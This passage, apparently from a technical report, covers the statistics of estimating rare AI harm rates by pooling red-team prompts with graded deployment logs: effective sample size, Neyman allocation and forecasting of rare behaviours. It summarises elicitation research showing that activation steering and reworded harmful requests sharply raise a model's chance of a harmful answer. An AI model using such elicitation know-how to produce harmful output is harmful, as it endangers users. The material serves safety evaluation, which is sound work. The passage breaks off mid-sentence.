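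The derivation above assumed that every verdict has the same variance. *balance* (2023), a paper on a Python package for reweighting biased samples, states the condition more fully. The formula measures the precision lost to "haphazard" weights, which are known constants unrelated to the mean or variance of the outcome. Testers who look for harmful responses choose prompts based on the outcome they expect, so their weights don't meet this condition.

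In large samples, the reweighted estimate, divided by the sum of its weights, has a variance of

[ (1 + χ²) θ(1 − θ) + Cov_D( w(X), (Y − θ)² ) ] / n_E.

The first term gives the Kish formula. The second is the covariance, over deployment conversations, between the density ratio and the squared distance of the verdict from θ. If harmful conversations occur mainly in contexts that the testers oversampled, where w is small, this covariance is negative and the Kish formula undervalues the evaluation, whereas it overvalues the evaluation if they occur mainly in contexts that the testers undersampled. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) derives the same structure for studies of medical treatments, with a Kish term and a remainder that depends on the outcome.

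In the example, the Kish term gives a variance of 1,222 (harms per 100,000)². The covariance term, which the formula omits, lowers this by 975, or about four fifths, to 248.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces how this term came to be dropped. The formula had spread through the simulation literature after a 1992 technical report that gave only part of the derivation, and the paper reconstructs the rest. The derivation ignores the small bias from dividing by the sum of the weights, approximates the variance of that ratio, and then approximates one of the terms in the result. The last step discards a remainder, which is the covariance above. A 1994 paper that helped to popularise the formula admitted that the remainder might not be negligible, but counted it an advantage that the result did not involve the quantity being estimated. Elvira et al.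 argue instead that this omission makes the formula a loose approximation at best, because how well a weighted sample works depends on the quantity being estimated.

The Kish size therefore always lies between 1 and n, even when the true variance is infinite or when a well-chosen sample is worth more than n random draws. Elvira and colleagues show errors in both directions when estimating the mean of a standard normal distribution from draws of another normal distribution. When the sampling distribution had the wrong mean, the formula overstated the true effective sample size, and by more as the mismatch grew. When it had the right mean but was moderately wider, the draws were worth more than the same number of draws from the target itself, because extreme values contribute most to the uncertainty about a mean.

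A sampled answer can be worth more than one ordinary draw, as Angell and colleagues showed with language models. They estimated how often a model answers a given harmful request by altering its internal activations to make it less safe, sampling answers from the altered model, and reweighting those answers to match the original. The estimates agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Their method oversamples harmful answers to one request, whereas a red team oversamples dangerous requests. In both cases, the gain comes from the correlation between weight and outcome, which the Kish formula assumes to be zero.

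The size of the error depends on how strong that correlation is. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studied the share of new cases covered by prediction sets calibrated on reweighted data. The variance of that share matches the Kish prediction when the density ratio is uncorrelated with whether a case is covered. Otherwise the two can differ, and at 90% coverage Pournaderi's variance formula limits the difference to a factor of nine in either direction. For a harm with a rate of 24.95 per 100,000, the same formula would allow a factor of about 4,000.

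### A harm-specific effective sample size

The remedy is to go back to the definition. A random sample of k graded conversations has variance θ(1 − θ)/k. If V is the variance bound from the previous section, the harm-specific effective sample size is

n_H = θ(1 − θ) / V.

In the example, θ(1 − θ) is 0.00024944. With ungraded logs, V is 247.86 × 10⁻¹⁰ and n_H is about 10,060. With all 100,000 logs graded, V is 7.42 × 10⁻¹⁰ and n_H is about 336,000, of which about 236,000 come from the evaluation.

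Before release, n_H has a simple approximation. When a harm is rare, v(x) is close to m(x), and V is close to the average of w(x)m(x) over deployment, divided by n_E. It follows that

n_H ≈ n_E / (average density ratio among harmful deployment conversations).

The Kish formula divides by the average density ratio among all deployment conversations, which is 4.90. Among the harmful conversations the average is 0.99, since four fifths have a ratio of 0.0125 and one fifth have a ratio of 4.95. The Kish formula therefore measures how well the testers covered deployment traffic as a whole, while n_H measures how well they covered the harmful conversations.

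Elvira and colleagues propose a similar correction, which multiplies each weight by the size of the outcome before applying the Kish formula. When the verdict is 0 or 1, only the failures keep any weight. With the expected 160 sensitive failures and 0.1 ordinary ones, the formula gives an effective number of about 2.5 failures. A developer would expect the same number of harms in 10,060 random conversations, so the two measures match.

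An effective sample size should be read together with the expected number of harms. Elvira and colleagues show this with draws from the target distribution itself. The effective sample size then equals n however rare the event is, while the error relative to the event's probability grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Here, an effective sample size of 10,060 conversations corresponds to 2.5 expected harms and a standard error of about 63% of θ. The 336,000 conversations after release correspond to about 84 expected harms and a standard error of 11% of θ.

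### Why the same prompts have such different values

Before release, the 10,000 prompts are worth nearly the same number of conversations, 10,060, only because a gain in sensitive contexts happens to offset a loss in ordinary ones. A random sample of 10,000 graded conversations would have a variance of 249, in the same units as before. About 196 of this comes from sensitive contexts, 50 from ordinary ones, and the rest from uncertainty about the mix. With the evaluation, the sensitive part falls to 2 because the testers wrote 8,000 sensitive prompts, compared with the 100 expected in a random sample. The ordinary part rises to 245 because they wrote only 2,000 ordinary prompts.

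Graded logs supply plenty of verdicts on ordinary conversations, so they remove the loss and leave the gain. If the developer adds only the 8,000 sensitive prompts to the logs, the first prompt is worth about 79 conversations, the last about 11, and the average about 29. If the developer then adds the 2,000 ordinary prompts, each is worth only about 2 conversations.

A prompt's value therefore depends on what the developer already has and on the harm in question. The next table varies the harm while keeping the prompts and traffic fixed.

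| Where the harm occurs | Kish size | n_H with ungraded logs | n_H with 100,000 graded logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often in every context | 2,040 | 2,040 | 102,900 |
| As in the example | 2,040 | 10,060 | 336,000 |
| Only in sensitive contexts, at a rate of 2% | 2,040 | 703,000 | 777,000 |

In the first row, the Kish formula is exact before release because every verdict has the same variance regardless of context. After release, the 10,000 prompts add only as much information as about 2,900 deployment conversations. The 2,000 ordinary prompts account for about 2,000 of these, and the 8,000 sensitive ones for only about 900, because sensitive contexts make up 1% of deployment and are no more harmful than the rest. For a harm like this, the developer would have learned more by grading another 3,000 logs.

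In the last row, a prompt is worth about 70 conversations before release. The ordinary prompts still have large weights, but they never produce failures, so the weights don't add variance. The remaining variance comes mostly from chance variation in the failures on sensitive prompts, and partly from uncertainty about how often users bring sensitive requests. That uncertainty about users limits how much any evaluation can be worth. With the harm rates of the original example and contexts from 100,000 logs, no number of prompts could raise n_H above about 6.3 million.

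A better evaluation can even have a lower Kish size. If 99% of the prompts were sensitive, instead of 80%, the Kish size would drop from 2,040 to 102, but with graded logs n_H would rise slightly, from 336,000 to about 350,000. A developer who used the Kish size to decide whether to add the evaluation to the logs would discard it just when it had become more useful. Maximising the Kish size is also clearly the wrong way to choose which prompts to write, though that is a separate problem.

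### Estimating the figure from the evaluation itself

Calculating n_H requires the harm rate in every context, which the developer doesn't know. In the example, using the observed rates before release usually makes n_H far too large. About nine times in ten, none of the 2,000 ordinary prompts produces a failure, so the developer estimates the ordinary harm rate as zero and concludes that the harm occurs only in sensitive contexts. This is the case in the last row of the table, and it gives an effective sample size of about 700,000, when the true one is 10,060.

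Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that this danger is general. Analysts often stop sampling once the estimated variance drops below some tolerance. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which analysts using this rule will very probably have stopped, no matter how far apart the two distributions are. The sample size in the proof is extremely large, but the paper's simulations show the same failure at ordinary sizes, because the estimated variance looks small until a rare observation with a large weight turns up.

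A more cautious calculation uses the upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary contexts. With zero failures in 2,000 prompts, that limit is about 0.15% at 95% confidence, which would make n_H about 2,290, close to the Kish figure. From the evaluation alone, the developer can conclude only that it is worth somewhere between roughly 2,000 and 700,000 deployment conversations. To narrow the range, the developer needs outside evidence on ordinary contexts, such as graded traffic from an earlier model, and an argument that the new model is not much worse in those contexts.

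Errors in the weights can also make an effective sample size misleadingly high. Weights that barely correct the mix are nearly equal, so the Kish formula gives them a high effective sample size. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two ways of weighting trial participants to resemble a wider population. As the simulated populations grew more different, the effective sample size of the better weights fell from 828 to 134. The other weights came from a logistic model that missed much of the shift, and their effective sample size fell only from 899 to 644. But their bias was four to seven times larger, and by the end their confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 58% of the time.

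### How small differences in many features add up

Two contexts are enough to explain the formulas, but a real conversation has many recorded features, and small differences in each can make test prompts and user conversations very unlike each other overall. Suppose every feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others, and that test prompts differ from user conversations by λ standard deviations in each of d features. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work out this case. The density ratios of independent features multiply. Each feature multiplies 1 + χ² by exp(λ²), so that

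1 + χ² = exp(dλ²).

With λ = 0.5 and d = 20, this is e⁵, or about 148, so the Kish size of 10,000 prompts is about 67. Half a standard deviation is a modest difference. The best guess as to whether a text came from a tester or a user would be right about 60% of the time using one such feature and 87% of the time using all 20.

The last column below gives exp(KL), a smaller measure of the same gap that comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis.

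| Features shifted by 0.5 | 1 + χ² | Kish size of 10,000 prompts | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,788 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 2,865 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 821 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 148 | 67 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 22,026 | 0.5 | 148 |

A feature adds nothing to χ² if it has the same distribution in both sources and is independent of the other features, so the number of features that differ matters more than the total number. In the inverse problems that Agapiou and colleagues study, the number of samples needed for importance sampling similarly depends on an "intrinsic" dimension, which can be much smaller than the nominal number of variables.

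Differences in spread can reduce the Kish size more than differences in average. Sanz-Alonso and Wang's general formula for normal distributions implies that χ² is infinite if any feature's variance is at least twice as large in deployment as in the evaluation, even though every possible context could occur in both. Such a difference is quite plausible for public benchmarks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur notes that the queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be much closer to real attacks. If they are, and most harm comes from attacks, the Kish size would be far too low for these benchmarks.

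In high dimensions, the Kish size is also hard to estimate from a sample. With 20 features, most of χ² comes from contexts so rare in testing that 10,000 prompts will probably include few or none of them. The observed weights would typically give an effective sample size of around 200, about three times the true 67.

### The KL requirement

Chatterjee and Diaconis measure the gap between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w(x) over deployment conversations. They show that a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient for importance sampling to work across a broad class of quantities, provided that log w doesn't vary much around its average. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, exp(KL) never exceeds 1 + χ². In the normal case, exp(KL) is exp(dλ²/2), which is about 12 for 20 features, while 1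 + χ² is about 148. They argue that sample sizes based on the variance are often much larger than necessary, because a few rare, enormous weights can inflate the variance even when the estimate is nearly always close to the truth.

Reweighting needs roughly 12 prompts to start working at all, and the theorem leaves room for a factor of about nine in either direction because log w has a standard deviation of 2.2 here. The weights multiply the variance by 148 when the outcome is unrelated to them. A developer who wants a standard error needs a variance factor like this one. The theorem does not justify dividing 10,000 by exp(KL) to get an "effective" 820 conversations.

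The requirement changes for rare events because the error must be small relative to θ. In the example, an estimate of 0 is useless even though it is within 25 per 100,000 of the true rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is then between the harmful deployment conversations and the evaluation, which is the average of log(w(x)/θ) over harmful conversations. The example then requires about 164 prompts, compared with about 4,000 random conversations (1/θ). Like n_H, this requirement depends more on how close the evaluation is to the harmful conversations than on how close it is to the traffic as a whole.

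But 164 prompts are far too few in this case. Among harmful conversations, w takes two values that differ by a factor of 396, so its logarithm varies too much for the theorem to be precise. An evaluation of 164 prompts would yield two or three sensitive failures and almost certainly no ordinary ones, so it would miss a fifth of the harm. The developer would need 100,000 prompts with the same mix to expect one ordinary failure.

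Chatterjee and Diaconis also propose a diagnostic that doesn't depend on an estimated variance. It is the largest single weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and they suggest a threshold such as 1%. In the case with 20 features, one prompt out of 10,000 would typically carry about 4% of the weight, so the check would give a warning. In the example with two contexts, the largest share is 0.05%, which passes, although the evaluation will probably miss every ordinary failure. Like the Kish formula, this check uses only the weights.

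### Using fewer features

If reweighting on many features reduces the effective sample size, the developer could reweight on fewer. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in the large-sample limit, removing features never lowers the Kish share of the sample. They prove the same for combining features linearly, provided the analyst chooses the combination using separate data.

They tested feature selection on ten public datasets, most of them padded with random noise to reach 32 features. They split each dataset into training and test parts so different that the Kish size was below 1% of the sample, then trained decision trees to predict a numerical outcome. Reweighting with the true weights on all the features made predictions worse than no reweighting in nine of the ten datasets, and raised the error by 50% on Californian house prices. When they selected the features most informative about the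 outcome and estimated weights on those alone, the error was lower than without reweighting in nine of the ten, and 16% lower on the house prices. For classification, reweighting on selected features beat no reweighting in six of the ten. These results are about prediction error rather than error in estimating an average, but they show that even perfectly known weights can do more harm than good when the effective sample size is tiny.

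The two authors warn that dropping features can discard useful information and break the assumption that outcomes are the same in both sources given the remaining features. The second risk is serious for harm rates. Suppose the developer in the example stopped recording whether a conversation is sensitive. Only one context would be left, every weight would equal 1, and the Kish size would rise from 2,040 to the full 10,000. But the estimate would be the raw failure rate of 1.6%, about 64 times the true θ.

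A feature is safe to drop if it doesn't affect the harm rate once the others are known. If only one of the 20 features in the normal case affected the harm rate, reweighting on that feature alone would leave a Kish size of 7,788 with no bias. The developer would have to know which feature it is, and selecting features in practice is part of computing the pooled estimate.

Graded logs make the problem much less severe. Suppose all 20 features are shifted and harm is equally likely in every context, so the testers' choices bring no special advantage. The 10,000 prompts then have a Kish size of 67, but by the variance bound, adding them to 100,000 graded logs would still be worth about 5,000 more graded conversations. As in the two-context example with thin overlap, no prompt needs an enormous weight with the logs included, and the prompts that resemble user conversations contribute almost fully.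 Poor overlap alone therefore doesn't make the evaluation worthless, though reaching the bound with 20 features requires a good model of the harm rate.

### Which figure to report

Before release, a developer should report n_H separately for each harm, along with the harm rates assumed in each context and the expected number of harms that n_H corresponds to. If the evaluation found no failures in a common context, the calculation should use an upper limit for that context's rate, or a rate from an earlier model's graded traffic, and never the observed zero. The developer should also report the Kish size as a measure of overlap. It is a reasonable default for a harm the developer knows nothing about, but it is not a safe lower limit, because n_H falls below it when the harm is concentrated in contexts the testers neglected.

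After release, the useful figure is n_H for the pooled estimate minus the number of graded logs. In the example, the developer would report that the evaluation added the equivalent of 236,000 conversations to the 100,000 graded ones for this harm. The Kish size of the evaluation is not relevant here, since the developer no longer relies on the evaluation to represent all of deployment. The observed rates are also safer to use at this stage, because the pooled data contain about five ordinary failures and 180 sensitive ones.

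Readers can check either figure only if the developer publishes the number of prompts, the number of failures and the share of deployment for each context. But Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes an "effective sample size", but it corrects for near-duplicate prompts, not for the mix of contexts, so a report that uses the term has to specify which kind it gives. Both kinds measure only precision, so neither would reveal whether testers' prompts fail more often than users' conversations in the same recorded context.

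## Which evaluation prompts reduce the uncertainty most?

The most precise estimate of θ comes from putting each new evaluation prompt in the context where it lowers the variance most. In the example with two contexts, 80% of the prompts are sensitive. Before release, the best mix is about 83% ordinary prompts, which would lower the standard error from 15.7 to 8.4 per 100,000. Once the developer has graded 100,000 logs, the best mix is all sensitive prompts.

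### The allocation that minimises variance

Suppose testers write n(x) prompts in context x. The harm rate they observe there has variance v(x)/n(x). Since θ weights this rate by the context's share of deployment, the context adds p_D(x)² v(x)/n(x) to the variance of the estimate. One more prompt lowers this by

p_D(x)² v(x) / [n(x)(n(x) + 1)].

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that a tester who always adds the next example where this gain is largest reaches the best allocation at every budget. The gain in a context shrinks roughly with the square of n(x), so the gains in different contexts gradually even out. When they are equal, p_D(x)√v(x)/n(x) is the same everywhere, and therefore

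n(x) ∝ p_D(x) √v(x).

Each context gets prompts in proportion to its deployment share times the standard deviation of the verdict. This rule, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, is called Neyman allocation. It reduces the variance within contexts to (Σ p_D(x)√v(x))²/n_E.

In the example, the product is 0.99 × 0.00707 = 0.0070 for ordinary contexts and 0.01 × 0.14 = 0.0014 for sensitive ones. The ratio is five to one, so the best split of 10,000 prompts is 8,333 ordinary and 1,667 sensitive. This split gives an estimate with a standard error of 8.4 per 100,000.

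Most of the prompts go to ordinary conversations, even though only a fifth of the harm occurs there, because these conversations are 99 times as common as sensitive ones and their standard deviation is only 20 times smaller. The standard deviation of a rare outcome is close to the square root of its rate, so it differs by a factor of only 20 even though ordinary conversations are 400 times less likely to end in harm.

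Even 8,333 ordinary prompts have only a one-in-three chance of producing any failures, so a single estimate will usually be near 20 per 100,000. If one failure occurs, the estimate will be near 32 per 100,000.

When verdicts differ in cost, Morikawa and colleagues divide each context's allocation by the square root of the cost per verdict. If expert review made sensitive verdicts four times as expensive, the ratio in the example would rise from 5:1 to 10:1. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives a version of the rule for individual prompts, which samples each prompt with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its own outcome. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that sampling in proportion to deployment share alone minimises an error bound that holds however variable the outcomes are, so it is a reasonable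 choice for a developer who does not know which contexts are dangerous.

### Why the answer reverses after release

The 100,000 graded logs and 10,000 prompts give 110,000 verdicts, which Neyman allocation would divide into about 91,700 ordinary and 18,300 sensitive. The logs already include 99,000 ordinary verdicts, more than that category's share, so all 10,000 prompts should be sensitive.

Before release, with the testers' 20/80 split, the gain formula implies that one extra ordinary prompt would lower the variance 400 times as much as one extra sensitive prompt. With the logs graded and no prompts written yet, the order reverses, and a sensitive prompt lowers the variance about 390 times as much as an ordinary one. This advantage shrinks as sensitive prompts accumulate, but the ten-thousandth still lowers the variance about three times as much as an ordinary prompt would. It would make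 sense to write an ordinary prompt only after about 18,800 sensitive ones.

The table gives standard errors per 100,000 for different mixes of the same 10,000 prompts.

| Ordinary / sensitive prompts | Before release | With 100,000 graded logs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1%, as in deployment | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 83% / 17% | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 50% / 50% | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| 20% / 80% | 15.7 | 2.7 |
| 0% / 100% | no estimate possible | 2.7 |

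A developer who wants one evaluation for both purposes could split the prompts evenly and lose little precision for either. The red team's habit of writing mostly dangerous prompts makes the estimate much less precise before release, but barely affects its precision afterwards if the developer grades the logs.

### Pilots and wrong guesses

Neyman allocation depends on v(x), and so on the harm rates that the developer is trying to estimate. A wrong guess doesn't bias the estimate as long as every context gets some prompts, drawn without regard to the outcome, but it does cost precision. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, gives a formula for the cost in experiments with a treatment and a control group, and it carries over to two contexts. If s is the share of prompts in one context and s* is the best share, the variance within contexts exceeds its minimum by the fraction

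(s − s*)² / [s(1 − s)].

For the testers' split, s is 0.20 and s* is 0.83, so the excess is 2.5 and the variance is 3.5 times the minimum.

Moderate errors in the guessed rates increase the variance only slightly, because only the square roots of the rates matter. If the developer's guess for ordinary contexts is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the variance rises by 7%. An error of a factor of ten raises it by 21%, and a factor of a hundred more than doubles it.

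Pilots for rare harms tend to produce a guess of zero. If the developer tries 1,000 ordinary prompts first, there is a 95% chance that none of them fails. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a developer who puts it straight into the formula will write no more ordinary prompts. Yamin shows that this can happen with any finite pilot of yes-or-no outcomes. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, find that allocation from a small pilot can do worse than an even split, particularly when the two groups are about equally variable or outcomes have heavy tails. A verdict that is almost always 0 and very occasionally 1 has an extremely heavy tail.

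Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. Allocating labels based on a small pilot gave between 4 and 38 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, depending on the budget, while an equal split gave about 1.4 times. Their method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Before each new label, the method draws a plausible variance for every group from a probability distribution that reflects the data so far, then picks the group with the largest gain under those draws. A group with few labels has an uncertain variance, so some draws will be high enough for the method to pick it again. However, the simulated error rates are hundreds or thousands of times higher than 5 in 100,000, and for a harm that rare the result would depend heavily on the distribution the method starts from.

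Yamin computes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints. Suppose a pilot of 1,000 prompts in each context finds no failures in the ordinary context and 20 in the sensitive one. With 95% limits, the ordinary harm rate could be as high as 0.3%, and the midpoint rule would assign about 95% of the next 10,000 prompts to the ordinary context. The resulting estimate would have a standard error of 9.6 per 100,000, compared with 8.4 for the ideal split. That is a good result given that the pilot found no failures in the context that matters most, but it is only slightly better than the 10.1 from an even split with no pilot. With two contexts, an even split never has more than twice the minimum within-context variance, whatever the harm rates are.

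Yamin also suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) of the n total observations, or about 460 for a budget of 10,000. The developer would learn something about sensitive contexts from a pilot of that size, but almost nothing about ordinary ones. Graded traffic from an earlier model is probably a better source. The new model's harm rates may differ, but a guess within a factor of ten is good enough.

Another model can supply the guess. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each test question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning, and labeled more questions from the groups with greater differences. On four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. On one of them, its squared error was 83.7% of that from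 uniform sampling, compared with 82.8% for the ideal allocation across the same groups.

Liu and colleagues apply the rule cautiously, adding 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. Because that estimate can't exceed 0.5, no group is sampled at more than 1.7 times the rate of another. They also tried choosing individual questions by the smaller model's uncertainty and correcting with weights, but this did no better than uniform sampling. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that the larger one found hard, and those questions received very large weights. These results concern right and wrong answers to exam-style questions, and a small model's uncertainty may be a poorer guide to where a large model causes harm.

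### More prompts or more responses to each prompt?

Language models answer partly at random, so testers can spend their budget on new prompts or on further responses to the prompts they have. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into variation between questions and randomness in repeated answers to the same question. For harm within one context, let B be the variance of the failure probability from prompt to prompt, and W the average variance of a verdict when the prompt stays the same. They add up to v(x). With J prompts and K responses to each, the observed harm rate has variance

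(B + W/K) / J.

Adding prompts reduces both parts, while adding responses per prompt reduces only the second. Therefore, if prompts are free and the developer pays only for responses and grading, no plan is better than one response per prompt. This applies, for example, when the developer takes prompts from a large store of old conversations.

When people write the prompts, repeated responses can pay. If a new prompt costs as much as c graded responses, the best number of responses to each prompt is

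K = √(c W/B).

Suppose one sensitive prompt in ten fails 20% of the time and the rest never fail. The harm rate is again 2%, with B = 0.0036 and W = 0.016. If a prompt costs as much as nine graded responses, the best K is about 6. A budget equal to the cost of 10,000 graded responses then covers 667 prompts with six responses each, and the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. For the same budget, the standard error is 0.44 points with 1,000 prompts and one response each, and 0.64 points with 92 prompts and a hundred responses each.

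The ratio of W to B has to come from data, and it varies widely. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of responses, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty, and found that randomness in the answers usually outweighed variation between questions. On one coding benchmark, the balance also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Randomness in the answers was the larger source of variance at a temperature of 0.8, and variation between questions was larger at 0.2.

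For harmful requests, wording alone can produce a large B. Angell and colleagues tested 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each of 309 requests and found that they shifted the probability of harm by orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewrite. In a check on 100 requests with 100 answers each, 11% of the original wordings produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the worst rewrites. Sampling one wording thousands of times would give a precise estimate of its failure probability, but that probability might still be far from the request's average across wordings.

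Rewrites of a request can't fully replace new requests, however, because they share its subject. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation due to the item, the wording and the repetition, each of which shrinks as testers average over more of them. But averaging within one set-up does not remove the effect of the choice of model, temperature or scoring method, so if the developer tests at one temperature and deploys at another, adding prompts won't correct for the difference.

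### Harms too rare to appear in either source

Suppose the developer finds no cases of a particular harm in 100,000 graded logs or in 10,000 sensitive prompts. The pooled estimate and its estimated variance are then both zero, although the harm may well exist, so an upper limit is more informative. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. The logs therefore limit θ to about 3 per 100,000. The prompts limit the harm rate in sensitive contexts to about 0.03%, and since these contexts are 1% of deployment, they add at most about 0.3 per 100,000 to θ. This limit is ten times tighter, but it applies to θ as a whole only if the harm never occurs in ordinary conversations.

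Testers can also estimate the small probability that a given prompt leads to harm, even when every sampled response is harmless. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with an error of about 10% by plain repetition requires around a million responses. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling requires fewer because it draws responses from a less safe version of the model and reweights them. In the ideal case, the altered model would give only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original, and a single response would be enough to determine the probability exactly. In practice, a stronger alteration produces more harmful responses but also moves the model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven.

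Angell and colleagues tested five open models. For each one, they used a tenth of their harmful requests to choose an altered version of the model, then compared 1,000 reweighted answers per request from that version with 10,000 ordinary answers from the original. As few as 500 reweighted answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on 40 harmless requests that might lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts, and it helped most where such answers were rare.

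The agreement between reweighted and ordinary answers is weakest as evidence for the rarest harms. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers would contain about one harmful answer, so the benchmark is noisy, and the comparison left out requests whose ordinary answers included no harmful ones. The automated grader's false alarms also keep the estimates above a minimum that better sampling can't lower. The tests covered only single requests to models that do not reason at length before answering. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers don't.

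Knowing each prompt's exact failure probability removes W and leaves B, so the improvement in the estimate of θ again depends on the sizes of B and W. In the earlier example, where one sensitive prompt in ten fails 20% of the time, knowing the exact probability for 1,000 prompts would lower the standard error from 0.44 to 0.19 percentage points. The gain can be much larger for very rare harms. If no prompt in a context fails more than 1% of the time, B is at most 1% of the total variance, so an exact probability is worth at least a hundred single responses. But a few unusual wordings with high failure probabilities could account for most of the harm, and precise estimates for the other wordings would not reveal them.

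### From single requests to a whole deployment

A developer who knows the failure probabilities of a sample of prompts can forecast the worst prompt that users will send. Let F(t) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most t. If users send n prompts, drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample, the chance that at least one has a probability above t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

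If one prompt in 1,000 is above the threshold, for example, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new prompts and over 99% for 5,000.

Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewrites. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as deployment. Forecasts from the evaluation set reliably predicted the worst-case risk in the deployment set. This was an easy test because, with 25 rewrites of each request split at random, almost every request would have had some rewrites in both sets. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but it is much weaker evidence for forecasts about new kinds of requests.

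The formula also can't account for prompts with higher failure probabilities than any in the sample. If no evaluated prompt has a failure probability above 10%, the estimated F(0.1) is 1 and the forecast is that no user will ever send such a prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from only the ten largest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation, where a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the largest probability should follow a power law in the number of prompts, so they fit a straight line on suitable scales and extend it.

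Suppose the highest 1% of prompts start at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the highest 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. The largest probability is then about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the largest probability will be about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% among 100,000.

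Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four models made by Anthropic. They extrapolated from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts from a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts had an average error of a factor of about 250. They were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

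Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key word. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

They also used the forecasts to decide which prompts to generate. To find the single most effective prompt, a red team with a fixed budget could take many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the figure for the forecasts was 79%. This goal differs from that of Neyman allocation, because the prompt most likely to cause harm may be one that users hardly ever send.

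Both forecasting methods assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from one distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails, though they note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. A red-team set clearly breaks the assumption for deployment as a whole, but the assumption might still hold within one context, such as requests for help with a scam. If one conversation in 1,000 makes such a request, 100 million conversations contain about 100,000 of them. If testers also word these requests as users do, the requests are draws from the distribution that the testers sampled, and the developer can forecast the worst of them. The forecast then depends on the ten most dangerous prompts in the evaluation, which are also the most likely to reflect a tester's skill rather than what an ordinary user would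 write.

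## How is the pooled estimate computed?

In the example with two contexts, a developer can compute the pooled estimate by hand. They calculate each context's harm rate from the pooled verdicts, then average the two rates, weighting each by its context's share of deployment. Real conversations differ in topic, language, length, tool access and other features, and most combinations appear at most once among the graded conversations. The developer therefore fits two models instead of calculating a separate rate for each context. A harm model predicts the chance of harm in a given context, and a source model predicts whether a conversation came from the evaluation set or the logs.

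### The steps

1. Choose the context features X. The developer has to record them before the model responds, and in the same way in both sources.
2. Train a classifier on all N logs and n_E prompts to estimate e(x), the probability that a conversation with context x came from the evaluation set.
3. Fit the harm model m̂(x) on the pooled grades from evaluation prompts and graded logs.
4. Average m̂(X) over all N logs, graded or not.
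5. For every graded conversation, multiply the residual Y − m̂(X) by a weight a(X), and add the products to the average from step 4.
6. Calculate how much each conversation contributes to the error of the estimate, square the contributions and add them up. The square root of the total is the standard error.

Steps 4 and 5 together give

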